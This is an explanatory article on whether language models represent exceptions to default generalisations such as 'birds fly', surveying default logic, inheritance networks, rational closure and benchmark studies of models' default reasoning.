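# Do Language Models Represent Exceptions to Inherited Properties and Rules?

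## What is an exception to an inherited property, and what would it mean for a model to represent one?

An exception to an inherited property is a member or subclass of a category that lacks a property the category's members normally inherit. The standard example in logic and artificial intelligence is a bird called Tweety. People who are told only that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies. When they learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw that conclusion without deciding that "birds fly" is false. Large language models have to handle the same kind of case when a question concerns a penguin, a car with a flat battery or a rule with an exemption. A model can reach the right answer in several different ways, and these can give different answers on cases that its training text didn't cover.

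In property inheritance, a member or subclass of a category receives a property because the category has it, as when we infer that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. The conclusion is a default, so it holds unless something known about the case blocks it. This reasoning is nonmonotonic because new information can make us withdraw a conclusion. In ordinary deductive logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians have built formal systems for default reasoning, in which a rule about penguins commonly overrides a rule about birds because penguins are the narrower class. Exceptions can also nest. In one test pattern from *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), animals do not fly, birds are animals that fly, and ostriches are birds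 that do not fly.

### Why "birds fly" is not "all birds fly"

"Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". Cohen (2022) writes in *Genericity* that, as far as anyone knows, every human language has generics, yet their meaning is far from clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that "most ravens are black" can answer the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" cannot. No single cut-off percentage could explain which generics people accept. They accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", though more than nine in ten are. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, although every duck that lays eggs is female.

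One penguin refutes "all birds fly" but not "birds fly". Listing the exceptions, as in "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, kiwis and so on", does not reliably turn the generic into a true universal statement. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024), in *Know your exceptions*, explain that nobody can be sure the list is complete, and that a single omission makes the universal statement false. The alternative is a catch-all clause, but "carnivores eat meat except those that do not" conveys almost no information.

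Sacco and his co-authors also distinguish exceptions from similar-looking counter-examples and errors. If someone claims that pupils can reach a school only by bus or train, and Bob arrives by car, Bob is a counter-example and the claim was wrong. If every student has a unique card number and the register gives Alice somebody else's, the register contains an error. But if students have no salary and Eve is a doctoral student with a bursary, both statements are correct, and Eve is an exception. A dog is not an exception to "birds fly", because nobody expected the generalisation to cover dogs. All of these cases appear in the text language models learn from, and the wording alone often does not show which is which.

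Exceptions differ in how long they last and how widely they hold. Flightlessness is permanent in penguins and applies to the whole subclass. A sparrow with a broken wing is an individual exception within a kind that flies, and a newly hatched sparrow is only temporarily unable to fly. The difference matters for testing because a model can learn that penguins don't fly from its training text, where the fact must appear many times. A particular injured sparrow may exist only in the question, so the model has to infer from the description that the default no longer holds.

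Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, built a test around this contrast. For example, airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but airplanes with broken engines are not. They took 199 pairs of a category and a feature and measured how strongly a model predicted the feature after different openings. In Pythia and OLMo 3, two families of models with public training data, the feature scored higher after an irrelevant detail (red) than after a weakening one (broken engines) in only 45 to 58 percent of pairs, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50 percent. At least 50 of the pairs were national or gender stereotypes, for which it is much less clear what should weaken the association, so the figure is probably not a pure measure of reasoning about exceptions. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that handles penguins correctly will also handle injured sparrows correctly.

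The most explicit framework for generating such cases comes from Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Penguins Don't Fly*. They write "birds can fly" as a conditional:

Bird(x) ∧ Fly(y) → can(x, y)

That is, if x is a bird and y is flying, then x can do y. An instantiation, a case where the generic holds, makes all three parts true together: owls are birds, and they can fly. (The conditional alone would not do, since airplanes satisfy it without being birds.) An exception keeps the first two parts and denies the third:

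Bird(x) ∧ Fly(y) ∧ ¬can(x, y)

Penguins and newborn birds both fit this definition of an exception. The x in it can be an individual, such as "my parrot", or a subclass, such as "owls", and a phrase like "young Arctic fox" counts as a subtype. The framework therefore does not itself distinguish between subclasses, individuals and temporary states.

It separates three types of generic. In a "principled" generic, such as "birds can fly", the property is strongly tied to the category but not essential, and an exception is a member that lacks it, such as a penguin. In a "quasi-definitional" generic, the property is essential, so every member has it, and an exception names some other relevant property instead. The paper's example is "stars produce light" as an exception to "stars produce radiation", which is meant to counter "stars produce *only* radiation". The example is odd because light is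 radiation. "Characterizing" generics, such as "cars have radios", can be read either way. Only the first kind of exception, a member that lacks the property, blocks an inherited property.

Allaway and her co-authors derived seven sentence templates from these formulas. They had GPT-2, an early language model, complete the templates under constraints on which words had to appear, and then filtered the output with trained classifiers. They obtained 12,562 instantiations and 6,297 exceptions from 653 generics. Exceptions were harder to produce, with 40 percent of the generated exceptions being true, compared with 71 percent of the instantiations.

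A side result from Allaway and colleagues shows how easily software treats a generic as a universal. They used a standard classifier that labels a second sentence as following from a first, contradicting it, or neither. Given "birds can fly", the right label for "penguins cannot fly" is neither, since the exception contradicts only "all birds can fly". Yet when they kept only the candidate exceptions that the classifier had labelled contradictions, the share of valid ones among the top-ranked outputs rose from 63 to 84 percent. In effect, the classifier's systematic mistake about generics helped identify valid exceptions.

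### Three ways to be right about penguins

A language model that correctly denies that penguins fly might be doing one of at least three things.

A language model might store separately the facts that robins fly, sparrows fly, and penguins do not. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses the extreme version of this, a look-up table that pairs inputs with outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 13, and a table of birds would have no information about a bird it doesn't list.

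A model might judge by similarity, expecting a robin to fly more strongly than it expects a penguin to, because a robin is closer to a typical bird. Yetman illustrates approximate matching with a translation program that has learned the French for "cat" and "kitten" and is then given "kitty". The program compares pairs of letters, finds that "kitten" is the better match, and outputs *chaton*. People also rely on typicality when they apply a generic to a particular case, so a model that did so would not be unusual.

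A model might instead hold a default and an override. Because penguins are birds, the model's general knowledge of birds favours the conclusion that they fly, but something specific to penguins cancels that one conclusion. Unlike with separate storage, "birds fly" takes part in processing the penguin. Removing the cancelling element should therefore make the model answer that penguins fly, whereas removing a separately stored penguin entry would only leave the model without information about whether they fly.

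We can tell the three apart by asking the model about an invented bird, such as a "torvy" introduced in the prompt. This is hard to do with real penguins because all three give the right answer about them.

| What the prompt states, and the question | Separate facts | Similarity | Default and override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torvies are birds. Do they fly? | No stored answer | Yes, for want of any reason to think them untypical | Yes |
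| Torvies are black-and-white birds that live on ice. Do they fly? | No stored answer | Doubtful, since they resemble penguins | Yes, since neither detail bears on flight |
| Torvies are birds that do not fly. Do they have feathers? | No stored answer | Less certain than for a typical bird | Yes |
| Torvies are birds that do not fly. Do crested torvies fly? | No stored answer | Probably not, if they resemble other torvies | No, by inheritance from torvies |

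The second and third rows matter most, but neither is quite conclusive. A model that answers "no" in the second row could be inheriting that answer from a further default about birds that live on ice. In the third row, an override should cancel flight and leave feathers alone, but how selective it should be is open to argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by the philosopher Robert Koons that the answer depends on causal ties. On this view, a reasoner who learns that a bird is flightless also has grounds to doubt that it has strong forelimb muscles, because those go with flight. A fair test therefore needs properties unrelated to flying.

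Experimenters invent some or all of their material for this reason. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) uses familiar categories with new properties. A model might be told that bears have the T9 hormone, then asked whether "my bear" has it. The model has no stored facts about the property, but it still has everything it learned about bears. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) trains models on made-up entities with made-up properties (a typical sentence is "bisder gruffles deakly"). No sentence names a category, so the hierarchy shows only in which properties the entities share. The closest relatives have six in common, and the most distant have two.

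The three accounts can also combine in a single model. A model might have separate entries for penguins and ostriches, which are mentioned often, and rely on similarity for a bird that rarely appears in its training data. A finding about one bird would then be weak evidence about another.

### What would count as evidence

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes a new list for every token, drawing on the tokens before it, and the last layer yields probabilities for the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they normally stay fixed when the model is used. What a model has learned about penguins is stored in its weights, which it uses to compute activations that represent the penguin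 in a particular question.

Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an activation to represent something, such as a penguin's flightlessness. The activation carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change, and the activation plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. An activation that encodes "does not fly" might still represent a plain fact about penguins. To represent it *as an exception*, the model must also use the default that birds fly and have something that blocks that default for penguins. Four grades of evidence bear on whether a model does this.

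The first is correct answers, which are easy to collect but settle the least. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to fetch her children from school along a route she has never taken. If she arrives, she may have had a map, but she could equally have tried every street, or turned right at every corner in a town where that happened to work. If she fails, she might still have had a map and met a road closure. Testing new cases does narrow the possible explanations. Yetman cites Li and colleagues, who trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello, with a quarter of the possible game tree missing. On ordinary games, which included many positions it had never seen, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal, which all but rules out a look-up table. Similarly, good answers about torvies would count against separate storage, but we would need the careful pairs of questions above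 to tell whether the model used similarity or an override.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether the bird in a sentence can fly. Probes are usually kept simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations contain either that information in an accessible form or something correlated with it. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose study Yetman describes, trained probes to separate true from false statements using LLaMA's activations. Accuracy ranged from 72 to 97 percent on the original statements but fell sharply on negated versions of them, in some cases to below chance, so the probes had probably learned to detect something other than truth. Similarly, a probe for flightlessness could be detecting "swims" or "lives in Antarctica". A failed probe shows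 little, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish information that is present, information in a usable format and information that a system uses. The retina's output, for example, contains enough information to identify an object, but identifying the object takes much more processing. Other states are easy to decode but have no effect on behaviour.

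Researchers use causal intervention to establish that a model uses a representation. They change the activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Nanda and colleagues altered an Othello model's activations to represent a square as "mine" instead of "yours", and the model's predicted moves then fitted the altered board. The matching experiment on exceptions would remove the supposed override while the model processes "penguin". If the default-and-override account is right, the model should then answer that penguins fly, still answer that they have feathers, and treat owls as before. If it starts getting everything about penguins wrong, the experimenters have damaged its knowledge of penguins and found no override. A null result is hard to interpret because networks often contain several routes to the same output, so blocking one may change nothing. A positive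 result would still leave open exactly what the altered activations represent. Baker and colleagues give the example of the part of the frog's brain that drives its snapping at prey. Biologists have known of its role for decades and still debate what exactly it represents.

The fourth grade is correct spread after a knowledge edit, which is a targeted change to a model, usually to its weights, meant to alter one stored fact. *TAXI* (2024), a benchmark with 164 subjects in 41 categories, tests for this spread. For example, if an edit turns a pitbull into a cat, the pitbull should also stop barking. An edit for exceptions would be subtler. If it makes robins flightless, a robin in a new sentence should stay on the ground but keep its feathers, and sparrows should still fly. If the model stores each fact separately, only the edited sentence should change. But a failure to spread may also come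 from the editing method, which can overwrite one answer without changing what the model normally uses to produce it. Success could result from similarity alone, since moving "pitbull" close to "cat" inside the network would bring most feline properties with it. Even when an edit spreads correctly, a causal intervention is therefore still needed to show what carried the change.

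## How does formal logic let a specific fact override a general rule?

To score a model's answers about torvies, we need to know which answers are right. Since the late 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have worked on systems that define which conclusions follow from a set of facts and defaults. These systems mostly give the same answers in simple cases but different answers in harder ones, so a model that departs from one system may match another. They don't explain how a brain or a neural network reaches its conclusions.

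### Reiter's default rule

Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, a survey from 1978, listed exceptions among the kinds of default reasoning found in artificial intelligence. Two years later, Reiter (1980), in *A logic for default reasoning*, proposed a formal system for defaults. Each default rule in it has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

If we know the prerequisite and have no evidence that the justification is false, we may infer the conclusion. The rule for birds is

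bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

In words, if x is a bird and nothing we accept rules out x flying, we conclude that x flies. We have to establish the prerequisite, that x is a bird, but the justification, that x flies, only has to be consistent with everything else we accept. The bird rule is a *normal* default, which means its justification and conclusion are the same.

A default theory consists of a set of facts and a set of defaults. An *extension* of the theory is a set of conclusions that someone could reasonably hold on the strength of it. The exact definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, amounts to guessing and checking. Guess a set of sentences, E. Then build the smallest set that meets three conditions:

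- It contains all the facts.
- It contains whatever follows from its own members by ordinary logic.
- It contains the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in the set and whose justification E does not contradict.

If the result is E again, E is an extension. The guess has to come first because a default that looks safe to apply early may conflict with a conclusion that another default adds later.

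A theory can have one extension, several or none. For example, a theory has no extension if its only default assumes that a statement is consistent with what we accept and then concludes that the statement is false. Applying the default makes its assumption false, but an extension can't leave out the conclusion of a default that can be applied. A theory whose defaults are all normal always has at least one extension.

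### From one extension to two

Suppose a theory has one fact, that Tweety is a bird, and one default, the bird rule. One guess for E contains "Tweety is a bird", "Tweety flies" and whatever follows from them. Nothing in this E contradicts "Tweety flies", so the default applies, and the construction gives back exactly E. A guess that leaves out "Tweety flies" fails the check, because the default would apply and add it. The theory therefore has one extension, in which Tweety flies.

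If we now add the facts that Tweety is a penguin, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies, then "Tweety does not fly" follows by ordinary logic, so every candidate for E must contain it. This contradicts the justification of the bird rule, so the rule no longer applies to Tweety. There is again one extension, and in it Tweety is a bird that does not fly. We have withdrawn the conclusion that Tweety flies but left the rule unchanged, so we can still use it to conclude that a robin flies.

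That version treats "no penguin flies" as a law without exceptions. But most of what people know about subclasses is no stricter than what they know about classes, so suppose that the penguin rule is a default too:

penguin(x) : ¬flies(x) / ¬flies(x)

We now know only that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are birds. If we guess that Tweety flies, the guess contradicts the justification of the penguin rule, so only the bird rule applies and the check succeeds. The check also succeeds if we guess that Tweety does not fly, with the roles of the two rules swapped. The theory therefore has two extensions, and Reiter's definition gives no reason to prefer either.

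Logicians distinguish two ways of reasoning in this position. A credulous reasoner accepts any conclusion that appears in at least one extension, and so can conclude either that Tweety flies or that Tweety does not. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, and so concludes nothing about whether Tweety flies. Almost anyone would say that Tweety, being a penguin, does not fly, but neither way of reasoning settles on that answer.

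### Choosing the right extension

The penguin rule should override the bird rule because penguins are the narrower class. Logicians call this the specificity principle. Reiter's definition does not include it, but we can add it by rewriting or ranking the rules.

To rewrite the bird rule, we put the exception into its justification:

bird(x) : flies(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x) / flies(x)

The facts about Tweety the penguin contradict this justification, so the only extension is the one in which Tweety does not fly. The rule still works for a bird of unknown kind, because it doesn't require proof that the bird is not a penguin. However, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, point out that each new default may force us to re-examine all the older ones. Suppose that elephants typically like zookeepers but typically do not like Fred, who is a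 zookeeper. The general rule about elephants and zookeepers would then have to name Fred as an exception, so the open-ended list of exceptions would reappear inside the rule.

The alternative is to leave the rules unchanged and rank them by priority. A *prioritised default theory* consists of facts, defaults, and an order of precedence among the defaults. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (Young, Modgil and Rodrigues, 2015) describes a way to build its extensions without guessing. A default is active if we have derived its prerequisite but have neither derived its conclusion nor ruled it out. We start with everything that follows from the facts. We then add the conclusion of the highest-priority active default, along with everything that now follows, and repeat until no default is active.

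For Tweety, we start with "penguin" and "bird", so both defaults are active. If the penguin rule has priority, we apply it first and add "Tweety does not fly". This contradicts the bird rule's conclusion, so the bird rule is no longer active and we stop with the right answer. If the order ranks every pair of defaults, there is exactly one extension. If it leaves some pairs unranked, we run the procedure once for each way of completing the order, and a sceptic accepts only the conclusions that every run produces.

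The order can come from something other than specificity, such as the reliability of each rule's source or the legal principle that later laws take precedence over earlier ones. In *Borhan*, software for prioritised defaults, Shahbazi, Khojasteh and Minaei-Bidgoli (2023) attach a fixed number to each rule when they write it. An order can even go against specificity. Young and his co-authors describe Alice, a research assistant who does not want to teach. Research assistants are academics, and academics have to teach. Specificity would favour the rule about research assistants, which expresses her wish, but if we rank her obligations above her desires, she teaches.

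People also disagree about how priorities should work when one rule depends on another. Suppose we know A and have three defaults, listed from lowest to highest priority: "if A then B", "if A then not C" and "if B then C". The step-by-step procedure cannot start with the highest-priority rule because B is not yet available. It applies "if A then not C" and then "if A then B", but C has already been ruled out. The result is B and not C, which overrides the highest-priority rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brewka and Eiter argue that the right answer is B and C, Delgrande and Schaub reply that the three rules are incoherent, and Horty defends B and C by reading the rules as conditional commands. This dispute does not arise in the penguin example because both of its defaults are available from the start.

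Specificity is a good guide only when we know something about the narrower class. Bacchus and his co-authors also give a case in which it seems to be bad advice. Suppose we know that between 70 and 80 percent of birds chirp, and that between 0 and 99 percent of magpies do. It is more sensible to use the figure for birds when judging whether a particular magpie chirps, because we know almost nothing about how many magpies chirp and have no reason to think they differ from other birds.

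### Inheritance networks and the Nixon diamond

An inheritance network is a diagram that represents the same kind of knowledge. *An Analysis of Defeasible Inheritance Systems* (Schlechta, 2007) defines it as a finite set of labelled points joined by two kinds of arrow, with no loops. A plain arrow from "penguin" to "bird" means that normal penguins are birds. A crossed-out arrow from "penguin" to "flies" means that normal penguins do not fly.

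To find out whether Tweety flies, we trace paths from "Tweety" to "flies". The path through "bird" gives yes, and the path through "penguin" gives no. Because a path also leads from "penguin" to "bird", "penguin" is more specific, so the path through "penguin" overrides the other.

Schlechta warns against preferring the shortest path, although that rule would be simpler. Suppose that Pim is an emperor penguin and that someone has also drawn a redundant arrow straight from "Pim" to "bird". The path through "bird" now takes two arrows to reach "flies", while the path through "emperor penguin" and "penguin" takes three, so the shortest-path rule wrongly concludes that Pim flies. Specificity still gives the right answer because it depends on the connection between "penguin" and "bird", however long the route to either.

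The same principle covers exceptions to exceptions. Mammals typically do not fly, but bats do, and baby bats do not. If Stellaluna is a baby bat, the rule about baby bats overrides the rule about bats, which would otherwise override the rule about mammals.

Specificity cannot resolve the *Nixon diamond*. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, and neither group is a subclass of the other. In Reiter's logic there are two extensions, as there were for Tweety before we introduced priorities, but here nothing in the facts and rules justifies giving one rule priority. Someone could justify a priority with outside information, for instance that being a Quaker is better evidence of pacifism than being a Republican is of its absence. Without such information, a sceptic draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

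Sceptics disagree about what follows from an unresolved conflict. Suppose, in the Nixon example, that Quakers tend to be doves, Republicans tend to be hawks, and both doves and hawks tend to be political. A sceptic who accepts whatever holds in both extensions will conclude that Nixon is political. In Schlechta's approach, conflicting paths cancel immediately, so no path reaches "political". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Horty thinks we can accept a conclusion that both extensions share when drawing it is valuable enough to justify the risk of error, but should avoid it as errors become more serious.

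### Are penguins still warm-blooded?

Penguins are exceptional birds with respect to flight, but they have warm blood like other birds. Reiter's logic handles this easily. Add the default that birds are warm-blooded:

bird(x) : warm-blooded(x) / warm-blooded(x)

Nothing about flight contradicts this justification, so the default still applies to penguins. In the version with two extensions, Tweety is warm-blooded in both, so a sceptic who cannot decide whether Tweety flies can still conclude that it is warm-blooded. This is selective blocking, in which an exception cancels only the property it concerns.

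Whether an exception blocks only one property depends on how we write the rules, though, because Reiter's logic blocks whole defaults. If we combine the two properties into one default, "birds fly and are warm-blooded", then a penguin's flightlessness contradicts the combined justification and blocks both conclusions. To block only the conclusion that penguins fly, we need a separate default for each property.

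*What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor, 1992) defines a different system called *rational closure*. It starts from statements of the form "if a, then normally b" and determines which further statements of that form to accept. For example, we might start with four rules: penguins are birds, penguins do not fly, birds fly, and birds are warm-blooded. To rank them, we treat them all as strict laws. A bird can satisfy all four, so the two rules about birds get rank 0. A penguin cannot, because it would have to both fly and not fly, so the two rules about penguins get rank 1. To reason about a penguin, we set aside all the rank 0 rules and use the rest. We correctly conclude that the penguin is a bird and does not fly, but we can't conclude that it is warm-blooded, because that rule also had rank 0.

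Logicians call this the drowning problem, though they differ over which cases the term covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies it to penguins that fail to inherit wings. Bacchus and colleagues reserve it for a stranger failure, which appears when we add the default that yellow things are easy to see and Tweety is a yellow penguin. Penguins are unusual birds, but nothing suggests that yellow penguins are unusual yellow things. Rational closure still gives no conclusion about whether Tweety is easy to see, because the rule about yellow things also has rank 0.

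There is some reason to be cautious about inferring the warm blood. Suppose most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. If we don't guess his hair colour and later learn that short Swedes are mostly blond, we can add that rule. But if we guess that he is blond and later learn that only half of short Swedes are, we have no rule to add to cancel the guess, because "short Swedes are normally not blond" would also be false.

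In *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, Lehmann traces the disagreement to two meanings of "birds fly". It can mean that typical birds fly, and since a penguin is not a typical bird, we can infer nothing about penguins from the statement. It can also mean that we should presume that any bird flies unless there is evidence against it, in which case we keep or drop each presumption separately. Rational closure captures the first meaning, and Reiter intended the second.

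However, this caution can block too many inferences. Bacchus and his co-authors recount a puzzle in which every species of bird is exceptional in some respect, and real species come close to this. If one exceptional property were enough to stop a species from inheriting the other properties of birds, we could infer almost nothing about a particular species from what we know about birds in general.

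Lehmann's repair, the *lexicographic closure*, keeps the ranks but gives up as few defaults as possible, protecting those of higher rank first. A penguin has to violate either "birds fly" or "penguins do not fly", so we give up the rule about birds, which has the lower rank. We keep "birds are warm-blooded" because it doesn't conflict with the rules about penguins. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) gives another example. Students are typically young and typically pay no taxes, but employed students typically do pay them. Under rational closure, we can no longer conclude that employed students are young, but under lexicographic closure we can, because being young is compatible with the rules about employed students.

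Like Reiter's logic, the lexicographic closure is sensitive to how rules are worded. If the only rule about birds is "birds fly and are warm-blooded", penguins, which don't fly, inherit neither property. If we add "birds are warm-blooded" as a separate rule, penguins inherit warm-bloodedness, even though the combined rule already implied it for ordinary birds. Lehmann gives an abstract example of the same kind and argues that any system based on presumptions will have this sensitivity.

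A purely statistical method can also give the right answers. Bacchus and his co-authors read "birds typically fly" as "almost all birds fly". They treat every possible world as equally likely, keep only the worlds compatible with what we know, and measure belief in a statement by the share of those worlds in which it is true. They prove that this method produces specificity, indifference to irrelevant details and inheritance by exceptional subclasses. Their reading doesn't suit every generic, since people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" even though almost no ticks do. Still, the result means that a language model could show all of these behaviours without containing anything like a written rule with a justification attached.

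### Five behaviours to test

The logic gives us five behaviours to look for. Suppose a prompt states that torvies are birds that do not fly, and that crested torvies are torvies that do fly. The model then has to answer questions about Pim, a new individual.

| Behaviour | What the model learns about Pim, and the question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a conclusion | Pim is a bird, so the model answers that Pim flies. Then it learns that Pim is a torvy. Does Pim fly? | No |
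| Specificity | Pim is a torvy and Pim is a bird, stated in either order. Does Pim fly? | No |
| Selective blocking | Pim is a torvy. Is Pim warm-blooded? | Yes |
| Indifference to irrelevant facts | Pim is a yellow torvy. Does Pim fly? | No |
| Exception to an exception | Pim is a crested torvy. Does Pim fly? | Yes |

The withdrawal and specificity tests are the least useful for separating the three accounts. A model could pass both by finding the sentence about torvies and repeating it, without using a default about birds. It could also pass some versions by following whichever sentence came last, so the order has to vary. An invented Nixon diamond, in which an individual belongs to two conflicting groups, is a useful control. If a model answers confidently about that individual but its answers change with the order of the sentences, its successes with torvies may also depend on sentence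 order.

Selective blocking is more informative, for the same reasons as the earlier question about torvies' feathers. But an override that worked like rational closure would block warm blood as well as flight, so a model that fails this test might still have a default and an override. The pattern of failures could help distinguish such an override from similarity, because rational closure drops every default about birds at once, whereas similarity should weaken them by degrees.

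Irrelevant facts, such as the detail that torvies live on ice, test reasoning by similarity in particular. In rational closure, a yellow torvy is as flightless as any other, because the rules give no reason to think yellow torvies are unusual. A model can therefore handle irrelevant facts correctly and still fail on selective blocking, so experimenters need to score the two separately.

A model can answer correctly about an exception to an exception while ignoring both exceptions. Flying is a yes-or-no property, so the second exception always restores the original default's answer. A model that ignored everything about torvies and applied "birds fly" would correctly answer that crested torvies fly. Similarly, a model that applied "mammals do not fly" would be right about baby bats. The answer about crested torvies is informative only if the model also says that ordinary torvies do not fly.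 A harder test gives torvies another unusual property, such as sleeping underground, and asks whether crested torvies have it. Crested torvies should fly and still sleep underground.

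## Do models reason correctly from general statements that have exceptions?

A model that denies that penguins fly may only be recalling a fact repeated many times in its training text. It can't recall facts about a kind of thing that an experimenter has just invented, so it has only the information in the question. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken published in August 2025, therefore uses both familiar and invented kinds. They tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning. For each pattern, they wrote one question by hand and produced 19 more with Claude 2's help, then added matching questions about invented kinds. One of these questions is whether, given that zarpies live in the ocean and Sue is a zarpie, we can "defeasibly infer" that Sue lives there too. "Defeasibly" means that the conclusion holds by default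 but new information could overturn it. The model may answer only yes or no.

Several of the patterns match behaviours that the formal systems require. The "penguin principle" uses the Tweety example to test specificity. "Independence" tests selective blocking. Given that dogs are hairy and have four legs, and that Fido is a three-legged dog, the model should still agree that Fido is hairy. Another pattern tests whether the model ignores irrelevant information. Blocks A and B are heavy, and heavy blocks are on the table, but A is not on the table and B is red. The model should still conclude that B is on the table, since neither A's position nor B's colour is evidence against it.

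Kirkpatrick and Sterken based their main score on 15 patterns whose answers are uncontroversial among logicians. Claude 3 Opus scored highest with 96.5 percent, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 96.0. Seven models scored above 90 percent and eleven more between 78 and 89. Code Llama 34B, a model specialised for programming, scored lowest with 6.5 percent. Answers about zarpies and other nonsense kinds correlated closely with those about real kinds (0.95 on average), so recall of facts about dogs or birds probably explains little of the high scores.

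Scores in the middle of the ranking are harder to interpret. Random guessing would score 50 percent, but a model that always answered yes would score about 80, because yes is the right answer in 12 of the 15 patterns. Phi-2 scored 80.1 percent, Llama 2 Chat 13B 79.9 and Llama 2 Chat 70B 78.1, and all three could have reached these scores by doing little more than answering yes. Patterns where the right answer is no are more informative. On the Nixon diamond, where two defaults conflict and no conclusion follows, the Claude models were right more than 80 percent of the time, while scores in OpenAI's GPT-4 family ranged from below chance to 100 percent.

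The order of two premises also affected accuracy, even though it makes no difference to what follows from them. Putting the more specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy on one pattern from 0 to about 80 percent. On another pattern, the same change lowered the accuracy of a version of GPT-4 Turbo to below chance.

### Why did writing out the reasoning lower the scores?

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step before answering, a technique called chain of thought. It usually helps with arithmetic and other problems that take several steps, but accuracy fell by an average of 11.14 percentage points among the 18 models that had scored above 75 percent without chain of thought. GPT-4 lost 12.6 points and Claude 3 Sonnet lost 16.3.

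Results varied widely around the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a third of a point, and four of the 18 models improved, including a May 2024 version of GPT-4o that gained 17.4 points. More than half of the total loss came from three models, Yi Chat 34B and the two larger Llama 2 models. Without them, the average drop would be about 5.6 points. The two Llama 2 models had scores that they could have gotten by always answering "yes", and with chain of thought their scores fell below 40 percent. Part of the average drop may therefore come from models losing a habit of answering "yes" that happened to suit the test, rather than from worse reasoning.

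The written explanations suggest what went wrong. In one question, the premises were that hummingbirds drink nectar, Frank is a hummingbird that doesn't, and Henry is a quick hummingbird. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that Henry's speed was irrelevant and that he probably drinks nectar, but then answered no because the inference was defeasible, "meaning it could be false". Its reasoning was correct until the final step, where it interpreted "can we defeasibly infer this?" as requiring certainty. In other explanations, models treated a single exception as refuting the generic, or dismissed a generic because it might not hold often enough.

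Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest two compatible explanations. Deliberation may lead models to overanalyse inferences they would otherwise get right, as it sometimes does with people, or it may expose a weak grasp of generics that a one-word answer conceals. The hummingbird example also suggests that "defeasibly", a technical word, is easier for a model to misread when it writes about it at length. The version of GPT-4o that gained 17.4 points from chain of thought also gained 16.3 when the prompt included a few solved examples, which would make sense if its main difficulty had been understanding the question.

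### Do models read "birds fly" as "all birds fly"?

For eight of the patterns, Kirkpatrick and Sterken added two versions that ask whether the conclusion follows *deductively*, meaning that it must be true if the premises are. With the generic premise "cats are cute" and the premise "Chuck is a cat", the right answer is no, because Chuck may be an exception and not be cute. If the first premise is the universal statement "all cats are cute", the right answer is yes.

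On this simplest pattern, the 28 models averaged 25 percent accuracy on the generic version, where the correct answer was no, and 75 percent on the universal one, where it was yes. They said yes about 75 percent of the time in both, so the word "all" made almost no difference to their answers. When the question asked for a default conclusion, they said yes only slightly more often, 80 percent of the time.

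The models could have produced these numbers by treating generics as universals or by tending to say yes. They didn't say yes to everything, because they did well when a premise directly denied the conclusion. Told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly, they correctly declined 87 percent of the time to infer that Tweety flies. All these results fit a crude policy of saying yes unless a premise directly contradicts the conclusion, which is close to how one of Reiter's defaults behaves. A model could follow this policy and do well on many default questions without distinguishing what is probably true from what must be true.

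People often accept "all ducks lay eggs" although they know that male ducks don't, a related confusion that psychologists call generic overgeneralisation. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, looked for it in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model. They asked each model for the five best words to fill the blank in "[blank] birds can fly" and counted how often "all" or "every" appeared. All four models overgeneralised to some extent. When the prompt also mentioned that penguins cannot fly, GPT-4 offered universal words less often, as it should, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 offered them more often. Ignorance of the exceptions explained little of the overgeneralisation. In a separate test, the GPT models would accept both a universal statement and an exception to it when the two came in different questions.

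Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether an exception would make a model reject a generic it had accepted. They took seven openly available models and kept only the generics that each model had accepted. They then showed the model another statement and asked again whether the generic was true. A generic can be true despite exceptions, but all seven models agreed with the generics significantly less often after seeing an exception. On a set of abstract generics such as "birds have property P", agreement fell to zero in four of the models.

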